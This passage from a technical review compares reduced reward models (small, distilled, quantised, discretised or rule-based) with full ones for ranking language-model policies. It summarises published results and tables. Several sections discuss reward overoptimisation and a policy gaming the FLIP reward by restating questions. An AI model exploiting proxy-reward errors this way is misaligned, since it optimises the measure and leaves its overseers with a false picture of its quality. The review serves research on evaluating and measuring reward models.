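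Even then, the team would know only about choices between single outputs. As Shang and colleagues point out, ranking accuracy gives every misordered pair of outputs the same weight, so it doesn't show whether the mistakes favour one policy. (Whether a high score on RewardBench 2 predicts good results in training is a separate question, for the experiments on optimisation.)

### Small models that guess the prompt

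Small language models do especially badly when simply prompted to judge responses. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) proposes an easier task for them, called FLIP. The small model sees only the response and writes the instruction most likely to have produced it. The reward is the word overlap between this guess and the real instruction, measured by the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the guess's words that appear in the real instruction and R is the share of the real instruction's words that appear in the guess.

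Suppose the prompt is "Name the largest city in Australia" and the response describes Canberra. The small model might guess that the prompt was "Name the capital of Australia". Three of the guess's five words match three of the prompt's six, so the reward is 0.55. A response that names Sydney would probably lead to a closer guess, but so would the incorrect response "Melbourne is the largest city in Australia". A factual error lowers the reward only if it changes the question the small model infers. For example, Wang and colleagues mention that answering "pandas" when asked for the animal that symbolises the United States can lead the model to infer a question about China.

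They tested 13 models of up to 8 billion parameters on 1,313 prompts from four parts of RewardBench 2. For comparison, they had the same models rate each response on a fixed scale, rank all four responses at once, or compare them in pairs. The table gives the average accuracy of the 13 models. Choosing at random would score 25%.

| Part of the benchmark | FLIP | Best of the three judging methods |
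|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 59.6 | 27.3 |
| Factual accuracy | 27.9 | 20.0 |
| Precise instructions | 23.3 | 18.0 |
| Mathematics | 27.2 | 21.2 |
| All four | 34.5 | 21.0 |

The paper's main figure, an average improvement of 79.6%, compares FLIP with judges that did worse than chance overall. Almost all of FLIP's advantage over chance comes from recognising off-topic responses. On that task, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters scored 72.2% using FLIP, close to the 73.4% that GPT-4.1 scored as an ordinary judge.

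Wang and colleagues also used small Qwen3 models as reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter language model, whose average score on five benchmarks started at 62.3. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge raised the average to 63.5, and a 4-billion-parameter judge raised it to 64.1. With FLIP, the same two sizes raised it to 64.6 and 64.9 respectively. Switching from judging to FLIP therefore improved the average more than switching to the larger model did.

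None of this compares FLIP with a fuller reward model, and the two would probably rank some policies differently. Policies that stay on topic but differ in factual accuracy would get nearly equal FLIP scores, and a policy that habitually restates the question would raise its score on every prompt. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the second problem but found such responses relatively rare.

### Distillation and score differences

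To distil a reward model, the developer collects prompts and responses, has the large model score them, and fits the small model to the results. A natural choice is to make the small model reproduce the scores themselves, but for ranking policies it is better to match the differences between scores. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, use a loss of this form. With r for the full model and r′ for the small one, the loss L is the average over pairs of responses of

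( [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] − [r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂)] )².

Suppose the full model scores two responses 7 and 6, and the small model scores them 2 and 1. The loss is zero, although each score is off by 5. An offset that applies to every response to a prompt can't change the ranking of policies that answer the same prompts, so the small model doesn't need to learn it.

A small model that matches only the full model's preferred response in each pair can still get the size of the score gap wrong. If the full model's scores for two responses differ by 1, a small model that scored them 2 and 1.9 could pick the right winner, but its gap would be ten times too small. If it shrank the gaps on essays but not on mathematics, it could misrank a policy that is good at essays. Under the Bradley–Terry model, matching the score difference also means matching how strongly the full model prefers one response.

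When y₁ is drawn from policy A and y₂ from policy B on the same prompts, the average of the quantity inside the large brackets is the full gap between the policies minus the simplified gap. The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so the two gaps differ by at most √L, where L is the loss. If L is 0.0025, the small model ranks A and B in the same order as the full model whenever their full values differ by more than 0.05. This guarantee holds only for the policies whose outputs supplied the pairs, so a low loss on general training data does not ensure that A and B are ranked correctly.

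Fisch and colleagues distil the reward into a policy instead of a smaller reward model. The policy's implied score for a response is the sum of two terms. The first is proportional to the logarithm of how much more probable the response has become since training began, and the second is hard to compute but depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's score is subtracted from another's for the same prompt. They prove that minimising their distillation loss gives the best policy under the full reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, provided the data cover all prompts and all pairs of responses. Their experiments measure the quality of the resulting policies, so only the arithmetic above supports using this loss to preserve a ranking.

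Other forms of distillation can build in a bias towards particular policies. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards*, train a small reward model without asking the large model for scores:

1. The large model, or teacher, answers each question several times. If one final answer makes up more than 70% of the results, it becomes the presumed correct answer.
2. A smaller model, the student, answers the same questions, and the developer marks its responses by comparing their final answers with the presumed one.
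3. The reward model learns to score the student's correct responses above its incorrect ones, and the teacher's correct responses above the student's correct ones.

The last comparison assumes that the teacher usually reasons more reliably than the student, which can reach the right answer by faulty steps. But the comparison also rewards writing like the teacher, so of two equally good policies, the one whose style is closer to the teacher's is likely to rank higher.

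### Lower numerical precision

A low-precision copy has the same structure and training as the full model, so any difference between them comes from rounding the weights. Shewale and colleagues measured this effect in eight reward models by comparing a 4-bit copy of each with its 16-bit original. Their study is the closest to a direct test of a reduced reward model against its full version.

A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, though each block of 64 or 128 weights has its own scale. INT4 rounding spaces the values evenly and picks the nearest one. NF4 spaces them to suit the usual bell-shaped distribution of weights. GPTQ uses sample inputs to choose the rounding that least disturbs each layer's output. The table shows some results on the 2,985 RewardBench pairs. The last column counts the choices that changed from correct to wrong and from wrong to correct.

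| Reward model | Method | Accuracy, 16-bit | Accuracy, 4-bit | Choices changed | Worse : better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | NF4 | 87.54% | 85.46% | 6.83% | 133 : 71 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | INT4 rounding | 87.54% | 82.58% | 12.33% | 258 : 110 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | NF4 | 88.41% | 88.38% | 3.99% | 60 : 59 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | GPTQ | 88.41% | 84.19% | 9.18% | 200 : 74 |
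| Qwen3, 8 billion | NF4 | 95.08% | 94.87% | 1.21% | 21 : 15 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | INT4 rounding | 95.08% | 94.34% | 1.61% | 35 : 13 |

Accuracy can hide changes in a model's choices, as in the third row. The copy's accuracy fell by only 0.03 points, even though 119 of its choices changed, because the new mistakes and the corrections almost cancelled out. GPTQ did worse than simple rounding, which changed 7.04% of choices on the same model, even though GPTQ reproduced the layers' outputs about three times more accurately.

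Rounding mostly reversed preferences that were weak in the original model. If m is the original difference between two scores and rounding adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the chance of a reversal is Φ(−|m|/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 16% when the difference equals σ and 2% when it is twice as large. The formula overestimated the overall reversal rate in all 30 settings tested with ordinary reward models, but it described the pattern well. With NF4, the share of comparisons with score differences within 2σ fell from 24.9% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 7.0% for the largest, which explains why smaller models have more reversals.

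If this noise is independent across outputs, it should mostly average out when a team ranks policies. For the smallest model with NF4, σ is about a third of the typical spread of score differences, and averaging over 1,000 outputs from each of two policies would reduce it to about 1% of that spread.

But some of the error is not independent. Shewale and colleagues tested the models on 1,260 mathematics problems, each with one correct solution and three wrong ones that another model had written to be persuasive. INT4 rounding raised the share of problems on which the smallest model preferred a wrong solution from 5.87% to 10.48%, so a policy that makes persuasive mistakes would gain from this simplification. The direction of the effect isn't predictable, since NF4 made models from a second family, GRM, less likely to prefer wrong solutions. INT4 rounding also shrank the smallest model's score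 differences on these problems by about 40%. A uniform reduction would leave policy rankings unchanged, but one that varied between types of prompt could alter them.

Each model also chose the best of 64 responses to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. The NF4 copy of the 1-billion-parameter model chose a different response from the original on 50.3% of problems, but the final answer differed on only 4.5%. Many changes were trivial, because the 16-bit scores had only 32 to 39 distinct values per problem and often tied at the top. On 34.5% of all problems, both models had a single top-scoring response and those responses differed. The effect on accuracy was too small to measure reliably.

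*Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) reduces such ties in document search by computing only the final scoring step in 32-bit precision, which adds almost no computation. The same change might help best-of-n selection, but it would help less with policy averages, where small rounding errors in the scores mostly cancel.

Shewale and colleagues say that a language model drafted their preprint and implemented the analysis, and that they checked every number. Their 64 responses per problem came from a single generator, so the study did not test whether the copy preserves the original reward model's ranking of policies. Scoring responses from ten different systems with both models would test this by producing two rankings to compare.

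### Coarse scores

Rounding to a fixed scale limits the error on every output, so the earlier 2e bound applies. But rounding can improve the scores if the fine detail was noise. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) that the fine detail often is noise. When the reward model Skywork V1 scored answers to a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon 2019, it gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won titles. It gave Jack Sock, who did not win one, −18.8.

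Discriminative ability is the chance that a better response scores higher than a worse one by more than a tolerance ε, and specificity is the chance that two equally good responses score within ε of each other. Suppose quality has two levels, one point apart, and a reward model adds uniform noise of up to half a point either way. Then discriminative ability is 1 − ε²/2 and specificity is ε(2 − ε). Their average is highest at ε = 2/3, where it is 5/6. Converting the scores to pass or fail, with the pass mark midway between the two levels, makes both measures 1.

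The levels of a real reward model aren't known, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them. They score each response four times while randomly switching off 2% of the network's units, to estimate how uncertain the score is. They then group responses whose scores are probably close together and give each group a whole number according to its position in the order. The table compares this grouping with the raw scores and with a simple split at the median, on prompts with several correct answers. The reference is the benchmark's labels, with all correct answers counted as equally good.

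| Scores | Skywork V2: discriminative ability | Skywork V2: specificity | GRM: discriminative ability | GRM: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 98.1 | 45.2 | 97.0 | 41.4 |
| Split at the median | 67.3 | 60.1 | 66.5 | 59.4 |
| Grouped | 96.0 | 50.4 | 82.6 | 78.5 |

Grouping caused a small loss and a small gain for Skywork V2, but a large loss and a large gain for GRM. The median split fails because it puts half of the responses in each class regardless of how many are correct.

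Grouping similar scores could help a team rank policies if small score differences contain a consistent bias, such as a slight preference for hedged language, because the bias would no longer separate responses of equal quality. But numbering the groups separately for each prompt discards the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose policy A scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 on three prompts, and policy B scores 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6. A has the higher average, 0.63 to 0.43. If each prompt gives 2 points to the better response and 1 to the worse, B wins by 1.67 to 1.33 on average. If scores 0.1 apart fall into the same group, the last two prompts become ties and A wins again. The ranking therefore depends on where the group boundaries are.

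### Linear scores and rules

A developer can also replace a learned score with a formula, such as a weighted sum of attributes like correctness and clarity. Some reward models already compute such attributes. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes one, ArmoRM, which predicts 19 interpretable attributes of a response.

When a reward model is a weighted sum of attribute scores with fixed weights, a policy's value depends only on its average score for each attribute, not on how the attributes combine in a single response. Suppose the full model gives 1 to responses that are both correct and clear, and 0 to all others. Half of policy A's responses are both, and the other half are neither. Of policy B's responses, 10% are both, 50% are correct but unclear, and 40% are clear but wrong. The full model gives A 0.50 and B 0.10, but an equally weighted sum of correctness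 and clarity gives A 0.50 and B 0.55, which reverses the ranking.

Rules take even less compute. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run tests on a piece of code. Shang and colleagues note that such checks usually ignore the intermediate steps, sometimes misread the answer, and rely on tests that can't cover every case. Misreading is a particular danger when comparing policies, because its frequency can depend on how each policy writes its answers. If policy A solves 70% of problems but writes a tenth of its correct answers in a form that the program can't read, its measured rate is 63%, which ranks it below a policy that solves 65% and writes them all in the expected form.

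### From pairwise preferences to one score

Replacing a preference model with a single score loses any circular preferences, like those in the earlier fruit example. Suppose policies A, B and C each always give one answer, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. No choice of scores gets all three pairs right. Equal scores imply 50% for every pair, which is wrong for all three. Scoring A 0.41 above B and B 0.41 above C matches the first two results, but it puts A 0.81 above C, which implies that A beats C 69% of the time instead of the actual 40%.

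The ranking can depend on which comparisons the developer collected. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit is a three-way tie. If the data contain twice as many comparisons for each pair involving C as for A against B, the fit gives B a score of 0.1, C a score of 0 and A a score of −0.1. Doubling the comparisons for the pairs involving A instead would put C first. Two reward models could therefore fit the same preferences equally well but rank the policies differently.

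Disagreement between people can cause a similar problem, even without a cycle. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that fitting Bradley–Terry scores to pooled preferences orders the options by their Borda count, which is an option's average chance of beating the alternatives. That order can differ from the order by average utility. Suppose 60% of people value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. B has the higher average utility, 0.94 compared with 0.60 for A. But A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher.

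Adding an answer C that everyone values at 0.5 puts B first, even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. A beats B and C 60% of the time each, for an average of 60%, while B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%. If a developer trains the full model on comparisons among all three answers and the simplified one only on comparisons between A and B, the two models will rank A and B in opposite orders even if each fits its data perfectly. Distilling the full model's score differences avoids this, because the difference between A and B stays the same whether or not C is in the data.

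## Experiments that optimise policies against an imperfect reward model

Most of the evidence on smaller and coarser reward models concerns existing outputs. But developers also use reward models to produce new policies, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning. To measure how much worse these policies are when the reward model is imperfect, researchers need to know the policies' true value, and collecting human judgments at every stage of training is too expensive.

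These experiments usually treat one reward model, the reference, as the ground truth. Researchers train other reward models, called proxies, to imitate the reference, optimise a policy against each proxy, and score the resulting policies with the reference. Because the reference can score any number of outputs, they can track a policy's reference score throughout training. The reference may be a poor guide to what people want, but this matters little when the goal is to reproduce a full model's judgments, since the full model can serve as the reference and the simplified model as the proxy.

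These experiments measure how good a policy each proxy produces, whereas a team with ten finished versions needs a proxy that ranks those ten correctly. A proxy can rank existing policies correctly and still fail on policies optimised against it. A proxy might also train an excellent policy even if it can't separate the two best existing versions.

### What happens as optimisation continues

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the reference and trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. As they optimised a policy against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising while the reference score rose and then fell, which they call overoptimisation.

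They measured the distance d from the starting policy as the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the gain in the reference score closely followed

gain = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the second d. With larger proxies, the peak was higher and came later.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gain from best-of-n then peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which means choosing among about 150 outputs. If a larger proxy lowers β to 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25, at about 1,400 outputs. With the smaller proxy, policies at distances of 1, 2 and 3.5 have gains of 0.75, 1.0 and 0.44. The proxy orders the first two correctly but scores the third highest, so it misorders both pairs that include the third, much as in the content recommender example.

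In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine hand-simplified rewards in four environments, including traffic control and a simulated epidemic. They varied how capable the agents were, for instance by enlarging their networks. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents earned more of the simplified reward and less of the true one. Sometimes the true reward dropped sharply once agents passed a certain level of capability. In the traffic simulation, where average speed again stood in for short commutes, small networks learned to smooth the traffic and only larger ones learned to keep cars from merging, so testing the small networks would not have revealed the problem.

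In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared reward models that shared a design and training data but started from different random seeds. The models had similar accuracy on test data, but gave quite different scores to the outputs of policies optimised against one of them, because those outputs are unlike the test data. Averaging several reward models reduced the problem but did not remove it, since some errors were common to all of them. A comparison of a simplified model with its full version should therefore include outputs from policies already optimised against the simplified model.

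### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well accuracy on pairs of outputs predicts the quality of the optimised policy. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 105,000 preference pairs. The only planned difference was the share of labels they flipped. The flips were nested, so a training set with 5% of its labels flipped would disagree with one with 15% flipped on 10% of the pairs.

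Each reward model then served as the reference, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. A proxy's accuracy is the share of output pairs that it orders the same way as the reference. The researchers also optimised a policy against each of the ten models, using the 2,733 distinct prompts of RewardBench. They did this with best-of-n, using 1,280 outputs per prompt, and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

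To compare results across references with different scales, they used the normalised drop ratio,

(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀)),

where J is the value under the reference, π₀ the starting policy, π the policy optimised against the proxy, and π* the policy optimised against the reference itself with the same settings. If the starting policy is worth 2, training on the reference raises it to 6, and training on the proxy raises it to 5, the ratio is 0.75. Despite its name, a high ratio is good. It's negative when the proxy leaves the policy worse than it started.

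The table gives the correlation between accuracy and this ratio. The last column gives the mean reciprocal rank of the policy produced by the most accurate proxy. A value of 1 would mean the most accurate proxy always produced the best policy, and choosing one of nine proxies at random would give 0.31.

| Optimisation | Kendall's tau | Spearman's rho | Pearson's r | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
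| Best-of-1,280 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| PPO, no penalty, main experiment | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| PPO, no penalty, later comparison | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| PPO, penalty of 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| PPO, penalty of 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| PPO, penalty of 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.38 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.66 means that ranking by accuracy puts about 17% of the pairs in the wrong order, and a tau of 0.47 means about 27%. Accuracy was therefore informative, but proxies of similar accuracy often produced policies of quite different quality. Wen and colleagues expected the weaker result for PPO because best-of-n is more stable and more local.

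They also expected a moderate penalty to make PPO more predictable, and the correlations at 0.05 support this. But the most accurate proxy became less likely to produce the best policy. The evidence is also noisier than it looks in the table. The two PPO rows without a penalty describe the same reward models and setting, yet their taus differ by 0.07, almost as much as those of the main experiment and the best penalty.

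None of these correlations measures whether two reward models rank the same policies alike. Wen and colleagues don't report that comparison, but the experiment's scores would allow it. Computing the ratios requires each of the ten reward models to score all ten optimised policies, so every model gives a ranking of the same policies. Comparing those rankings would give a tau for each pair of models.

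In another experiment, they varied the size of the reward models instead of the labels, training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on the same data. This is closer to replacing a full model with a smaller one, although they tested only best-of-n. Accuracy predicted the outcome much better here than among ten reward models trained on growing shares of one dataset. They suggest that those ten models may have been too similar in accuracy to tell apart.

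### Which outputs predict the result

Wen and colleagues also looked for test outputs that would make accuracy a better predictor. They drew several outputs for each prompt, ranked them by reference score, and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the better output in each pair came from the middle of the ranking and the worse one from the bottom. For PPO, it predicted best when the better output came from near the top and the worse one from the middle.

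Their explanation is that PPO changes the policy more, so it soon produces mainly outputs that the reference ranks highly, and errors among those outputs decide the result. This is plausible for PPO but less convincing for best-of-n, since keeping one output in 1,280 also selects from the very top of the proxy's ranking. For teams comparing strong policies, the PPO result at least suggests checking the simplified model on pairs of good and very good outputs, which may be too rare in general test sets.

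The source of the outputs made less difference. For best-of-n, the Spearman correlation was 0.64 when the researchers tested proxies on outputs from the model they then optimised, compared with 0.75 when they used the original benchmark's mixed outputs. For PPO, outputs from the optimised model gave the higher correlation, 0.65 compared with 0.61, but this difference is about the size of the variation between random samples of outputs.

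The kind of prompt mattered more, especially for best-of-n. There, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome on mathematics, whereas the correlation for accuracy on the other categories was at most 0.34. Under PPO, the correlation for accuracy on mathematics was only 0.15. Best-of-n treats each prompt separately, but PPO trains one policy on all prompts together, so what the policy learns from one category can affect its answers in another.

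Scoring five outputs per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. With a fixed total number of outputs, adding outputs per prompt generally helped more than adding prompts. The advantage shrank or disappeared when Wen and colleagues fixed the number of human comparisons instead, since sorting five outputs takes more comparisons than sorting two. A team that measures agreement with a full model avoids this problem, because its workload depends on the number of outputs scored, not the number of comparisons.

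### Why equal accuracy can lead to different policies

The simplest account of overoptimisation treats the proxy's score as the reference score plus independent noise. Selecting a high proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for luck. If both the reference scores and the noise follow normal distributions, with standard deviations σ and ε, a fixed share of any gain in the proxy's score is real:

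share = σ² / (σ² + ε²).

Wen and colleagues relate this share to accuracy numerically, but under their assumptions the share is also equal to cos²(πm), where m is the fraction of output pairs that the proxy misorders. If the proxy misorders 10% of pairs, 90% of the gain measured by the proxy is real. This falls to 65% if it misorders 20% of pairs, and to 35% if it misorders 30%.

On this account, accuracy would fully determine the outcome, and stronger optimisation would never lower the reference score, because a fixed positive share of every gain would be real. The measurements fit this account only in some cases. When the reference was the reward model trained on unflipped labels, its score hardly fell as Wen and colleagues increased n. But when the reference was the model trained with 15% of labels flipped, the score fell noticeably under nearly all the proxies, including some about as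 accurate as proxies in the first case.

Such a decline can occur only if the proxy overrates a particular kind of output, so that stronger selection picks more of that kind. Independent noise can't produce it. Accuracy measures how many pairs a proxy misorders, but not whether the errors share a pattern that optimisation can exploit.

### Benchmarks checked against optimised policies

Because optimising a policy takes a lot of compute, developers usually choose a reward model by its benchmark score. Three benchmark papers test whether higher-scoring reward models produce better policies, but none of them uses a fuller version of each reward model as the reference.

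*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes training language models with different reward models, releasing them on Chatbot Arena, and collecting 12,190 human votes on them. The paper's benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has one part based on human preferences and another based on questions with verifiable answers. The votes give direct evidence of what people thought of the trained policies, which a stand-in reward model can't provide. But even if a policy trained with a simplified reward model won these votes, the simplified model might still rank policies differently from the full model it replaced.

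In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers from one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to questions from other benchmarks on mathematics, coding, general knowledge and following instructions. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with their average results on these other benchmarks. The correlation was this high partly because the reward models varied widely in quality and the researchers deliberately used a fairly weak language model. Stronger language models answered so many questions correctly that the choice among their answers hardly mattered.

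They then trained the same language model by PPO with 17 of the reward models, six of which are in the table. The best-of-16 and PPO columns average over different sets of tasks, so their scores can't be compared. Before training, the language model scored 54.1 on the tasks in the PPO column.

| Starting model of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
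| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | Skywork and Tulu | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model in the first row had the best benchmark score and the best result for best-of-16, but ranked fifteenth of 17 for PPO. Across all 17 reward models, the tau-b calculated from the published scores is 0.66 between RewardBench 2 and best-of-16, and −0.12 between RewardBench 2 and PPO. The human-preference part of Preference Proxy Evaluations was not much better at predicting the same PPO results, with a tau-b of 0.14.

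Malik and colleagues attribute most of this to lineage, meaning whether the reward model and the policy descend from the same trained model. The three reward models that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct all did badly when used to train the Tulu policy, even though both families derive from the same base model. Two reward models from the Tulu line also did worse when their preference data didn't include the kind of prompts used for PPO. Once a reward model was good enough and matched the policy in lineage and prompts, a higher benchmark score made no visible difference. Across the nine such models, benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, while PPO results stayed between 59.5 and 60.7.

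This finding means that a distilled reward model that starts from a different language model may agree with the full model on most test pairs and still be a poor replacement in training. The evidence is limited to one policy and three mismatched reward models, and every reward model tested split text into tokens in the same way as the policy. However, the gap remained with a weaker penalty.

A reward model's lineage may also affect how it ranks finished systems. Malik and colleagues had many reward models score answers from eight language models to 977 prompts, and found that reward models slightly favour answers from the same model family as their own base model. They compared how different reward models ranked the same answers, so differences in quality between the language models don't explain the effect. If the full model started from Llama and its replacement from Qwen, we would expect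 the replacement to rank Qwen systems higher and Llama systems lower than the full model does.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models recognise what a particular user wants, using pairs of good answers in which only one meets the user's own criteria. The study used six reward models to guide a small language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, and a larger language model scored the results against the users' criteria. Spearman's rho between the reward models' benchmark accuracy and these scores was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. The table gives averages over the three subject areas. The small model scored 0.136 without guidance from a reward model.

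| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7 billion | 70.9% | 0.2261 | 0.3332 |
| Skywork V2, 8 billion | 68.5% | 0.1871 | 0.1419 |
| Skywork V2, 1 billion | 66.9% | 0.1904 | 0.1653 |
| Skywork V2, 3 billion | 66.8% | 0.1895 | 0.0933 |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 65.9% | 0.1793 | 0.0768 |
| InternLM2, 1.8 billion | 54.4% | 0.2193 | 0.3287 |

Ma and colleagues describe their benchmark as a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy. Its correlations are higher than those of the two personalised benchmarks they compare it with, but six reward models are too few to support the claim. A random ordering of six models would give a rho of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time, and at least 0.26 about a third of the time. The paper's narrow confidence intervals for each model's accuracy reflect the number of test pairs, but don't include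 the uncertainty from having only six reward models or from variation between PPO runs.

Most of the disagreement comes from the smallest InternLM2 reward model, which was the least accurate by far yet produced the second-best policy with both methods. Without it, rho would be 0.70 for best-of-16 and 0.90 for PPO. There is no good reason to exclude it, though, because a team would want a benchmark to identify small reward models that do unexpectedly well or badly. The largest InternLM2 model produced the worst policy with both methods, and PPO with it left the policy worse than before training.

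The two methods ranked these six reward models almost identically (rho = 0.94), but in the RewardBench 2 experiments the best reward model for best-of-16 was among the worst for PPO. Best-of-n takes much less compute than a training run, but whether it can replace one seems to depend on the reward models and the policy.

### Errors that harm and errors that help

Wen and colleagues found a moderate link between accuracy and outcome among reward models that differed mainly in label noise, while Shang and colleagues found a weaker link among reward models that differed in many ways. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 publicly available reward models, running each combination three times, and measured the improvement with ArmoRM as the reference. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and improvement was always below 0.4, and it was negative for some language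 models.

Their explanation starts from how reinforcement learning moves probability between outputs. In a simplified setting, where outputs share no features, each output has a number called a logit that determines its probability, and training changes the logit of output y at the rate

π(y) · [r′(y) − J′],

where π(y) is the output's current probability, r′(y) its score under the proxy, and J′ the policy's current average score. An output gains from training only if it scores above the average, and a common output moves faster than a rare one. An error can therefore have several effects, depending on where it occurs.

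Errors on outputs that score below the current average are usually benign. If the proxy gives an output 0.2 when it should give 0.4, and the policy already averages 0.6, training makes the output less probable either way. Errors on outputs that the starting policy almost never produces are also usually benign, as mentioned earlier.

The best-known harmful error is scoring a bad output above the best one, since training then leads to the bad output. A subtler error is giving a middling score to a bad but common output. The policy may move towards that output and stay there for a long time, even though the reward model still ranks the best output first.

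Beneficial errors in the proxy reward keep the policy from getting stuck on a mediocre output. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre output has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all the others have a reward of −1. With correct rewards, the policy's average reward is −0.44. The best output's logit rises at a rate of 0.014 and the mediocre one's at 0.372, about 26 times faster. The policy soon produces almost nothing but the mediocre output, and then learns very slowly because its outputs hardly vary. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the average falls to −0.98. The best output's logit then rises at a rate of 0.020, while the mediocre one's slowly falls. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long when the best output is rare enough at the start.

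This error would ruin the proxy for ranking policies, because a policy that always gives the mediocre answer would score the same as one that always gives the worst. Shang and colleagues point out that an error can help training even if it changes the order of policies, and can slow training even if it preserves the order. A developer may therefore need one simplified model to train policies and another to compare them.

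Shang and colleagues compared partial credit with coarser pass/fail grading by training a language model to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. Partial credit gave half a point for each constraint met, while pass/fail grading gave a point only if the response met both. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, it could learn only the easier one with partial credit but both with pass/fail grading. However, partial credit sometimes worked where pass/fail grading failed, and a policy that never fully succeeds learns nothing from pass/fail grading.

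To make accuracy a better predictor, Shang and colleagues stopped counting errors that are unlikely to do harm. Under ordinary accuracy, a case is correct only if the preferred output scores above every rejected one. Under their harm-aware accuracy, it is also correct if every rejected output scores below the policy's average on that prompt. For example, if the preferred output scores 0.3, a rejected one scores 0.4 and the policy averages 0.6, the case is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under the harm-aware version. Computing harm-aware accuracy requires sampling from the policy, so the same reward model can have a different accuracy for each policy.

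Harm-aware accuracy usually correlated more strongly with the improvement than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually lost less than choosing by ordinary accuracy. But its correlation also stayed below 0.4. Giving less weight to improbable outputs, which the theory also suggests, didn't help consistently. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the improvement much less well than accuracy on prompts from the training set. Shang and colleagues suspect that there is a limit to how well any measure based only on the order of outputs can predict the improvement, because it contains so little information about the reference scores.

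Harm-aware accuracy is the wrong measure for ranking finished policies. An output that scores below a policy's average still counts towards that average, so an error on it can change the policy's rank.

### Whether the size of score differences matters

If only the order of scores mattered, a team could simplify a reward model much further by keeping only its ranking of the outputs for each prompt. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on these rankings is the better way to use learned rewards. Reward models learn from comparisons, so they should be more reliable about which of two outputs is better than about how much better it is.

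Choi and colleagues modify GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several outputs for a prompt, subtracts their mean score from each score, and divides by the standard deviation. The resulting values determine how strongly training encourages or discourages each output. Their method replaces these values with equally spaced numbers from 2 for the best output to −2 for the worst. With eight outputs, the second-best always gets 1.43, however far its score is below the best one.

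They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on tasks such as summarisation and chat, using a Skywork reward model. The rank-based method reached higher reward than GRPO throughout training, and a language model judge chose its outputs over GRPO's at most stages. It also reached GRPO's final reward in fewer steps. The judge chose the policy from that earlier step over GRPO's final policy 52% of the time, so the two were about equally good and the main benefit was faster training.

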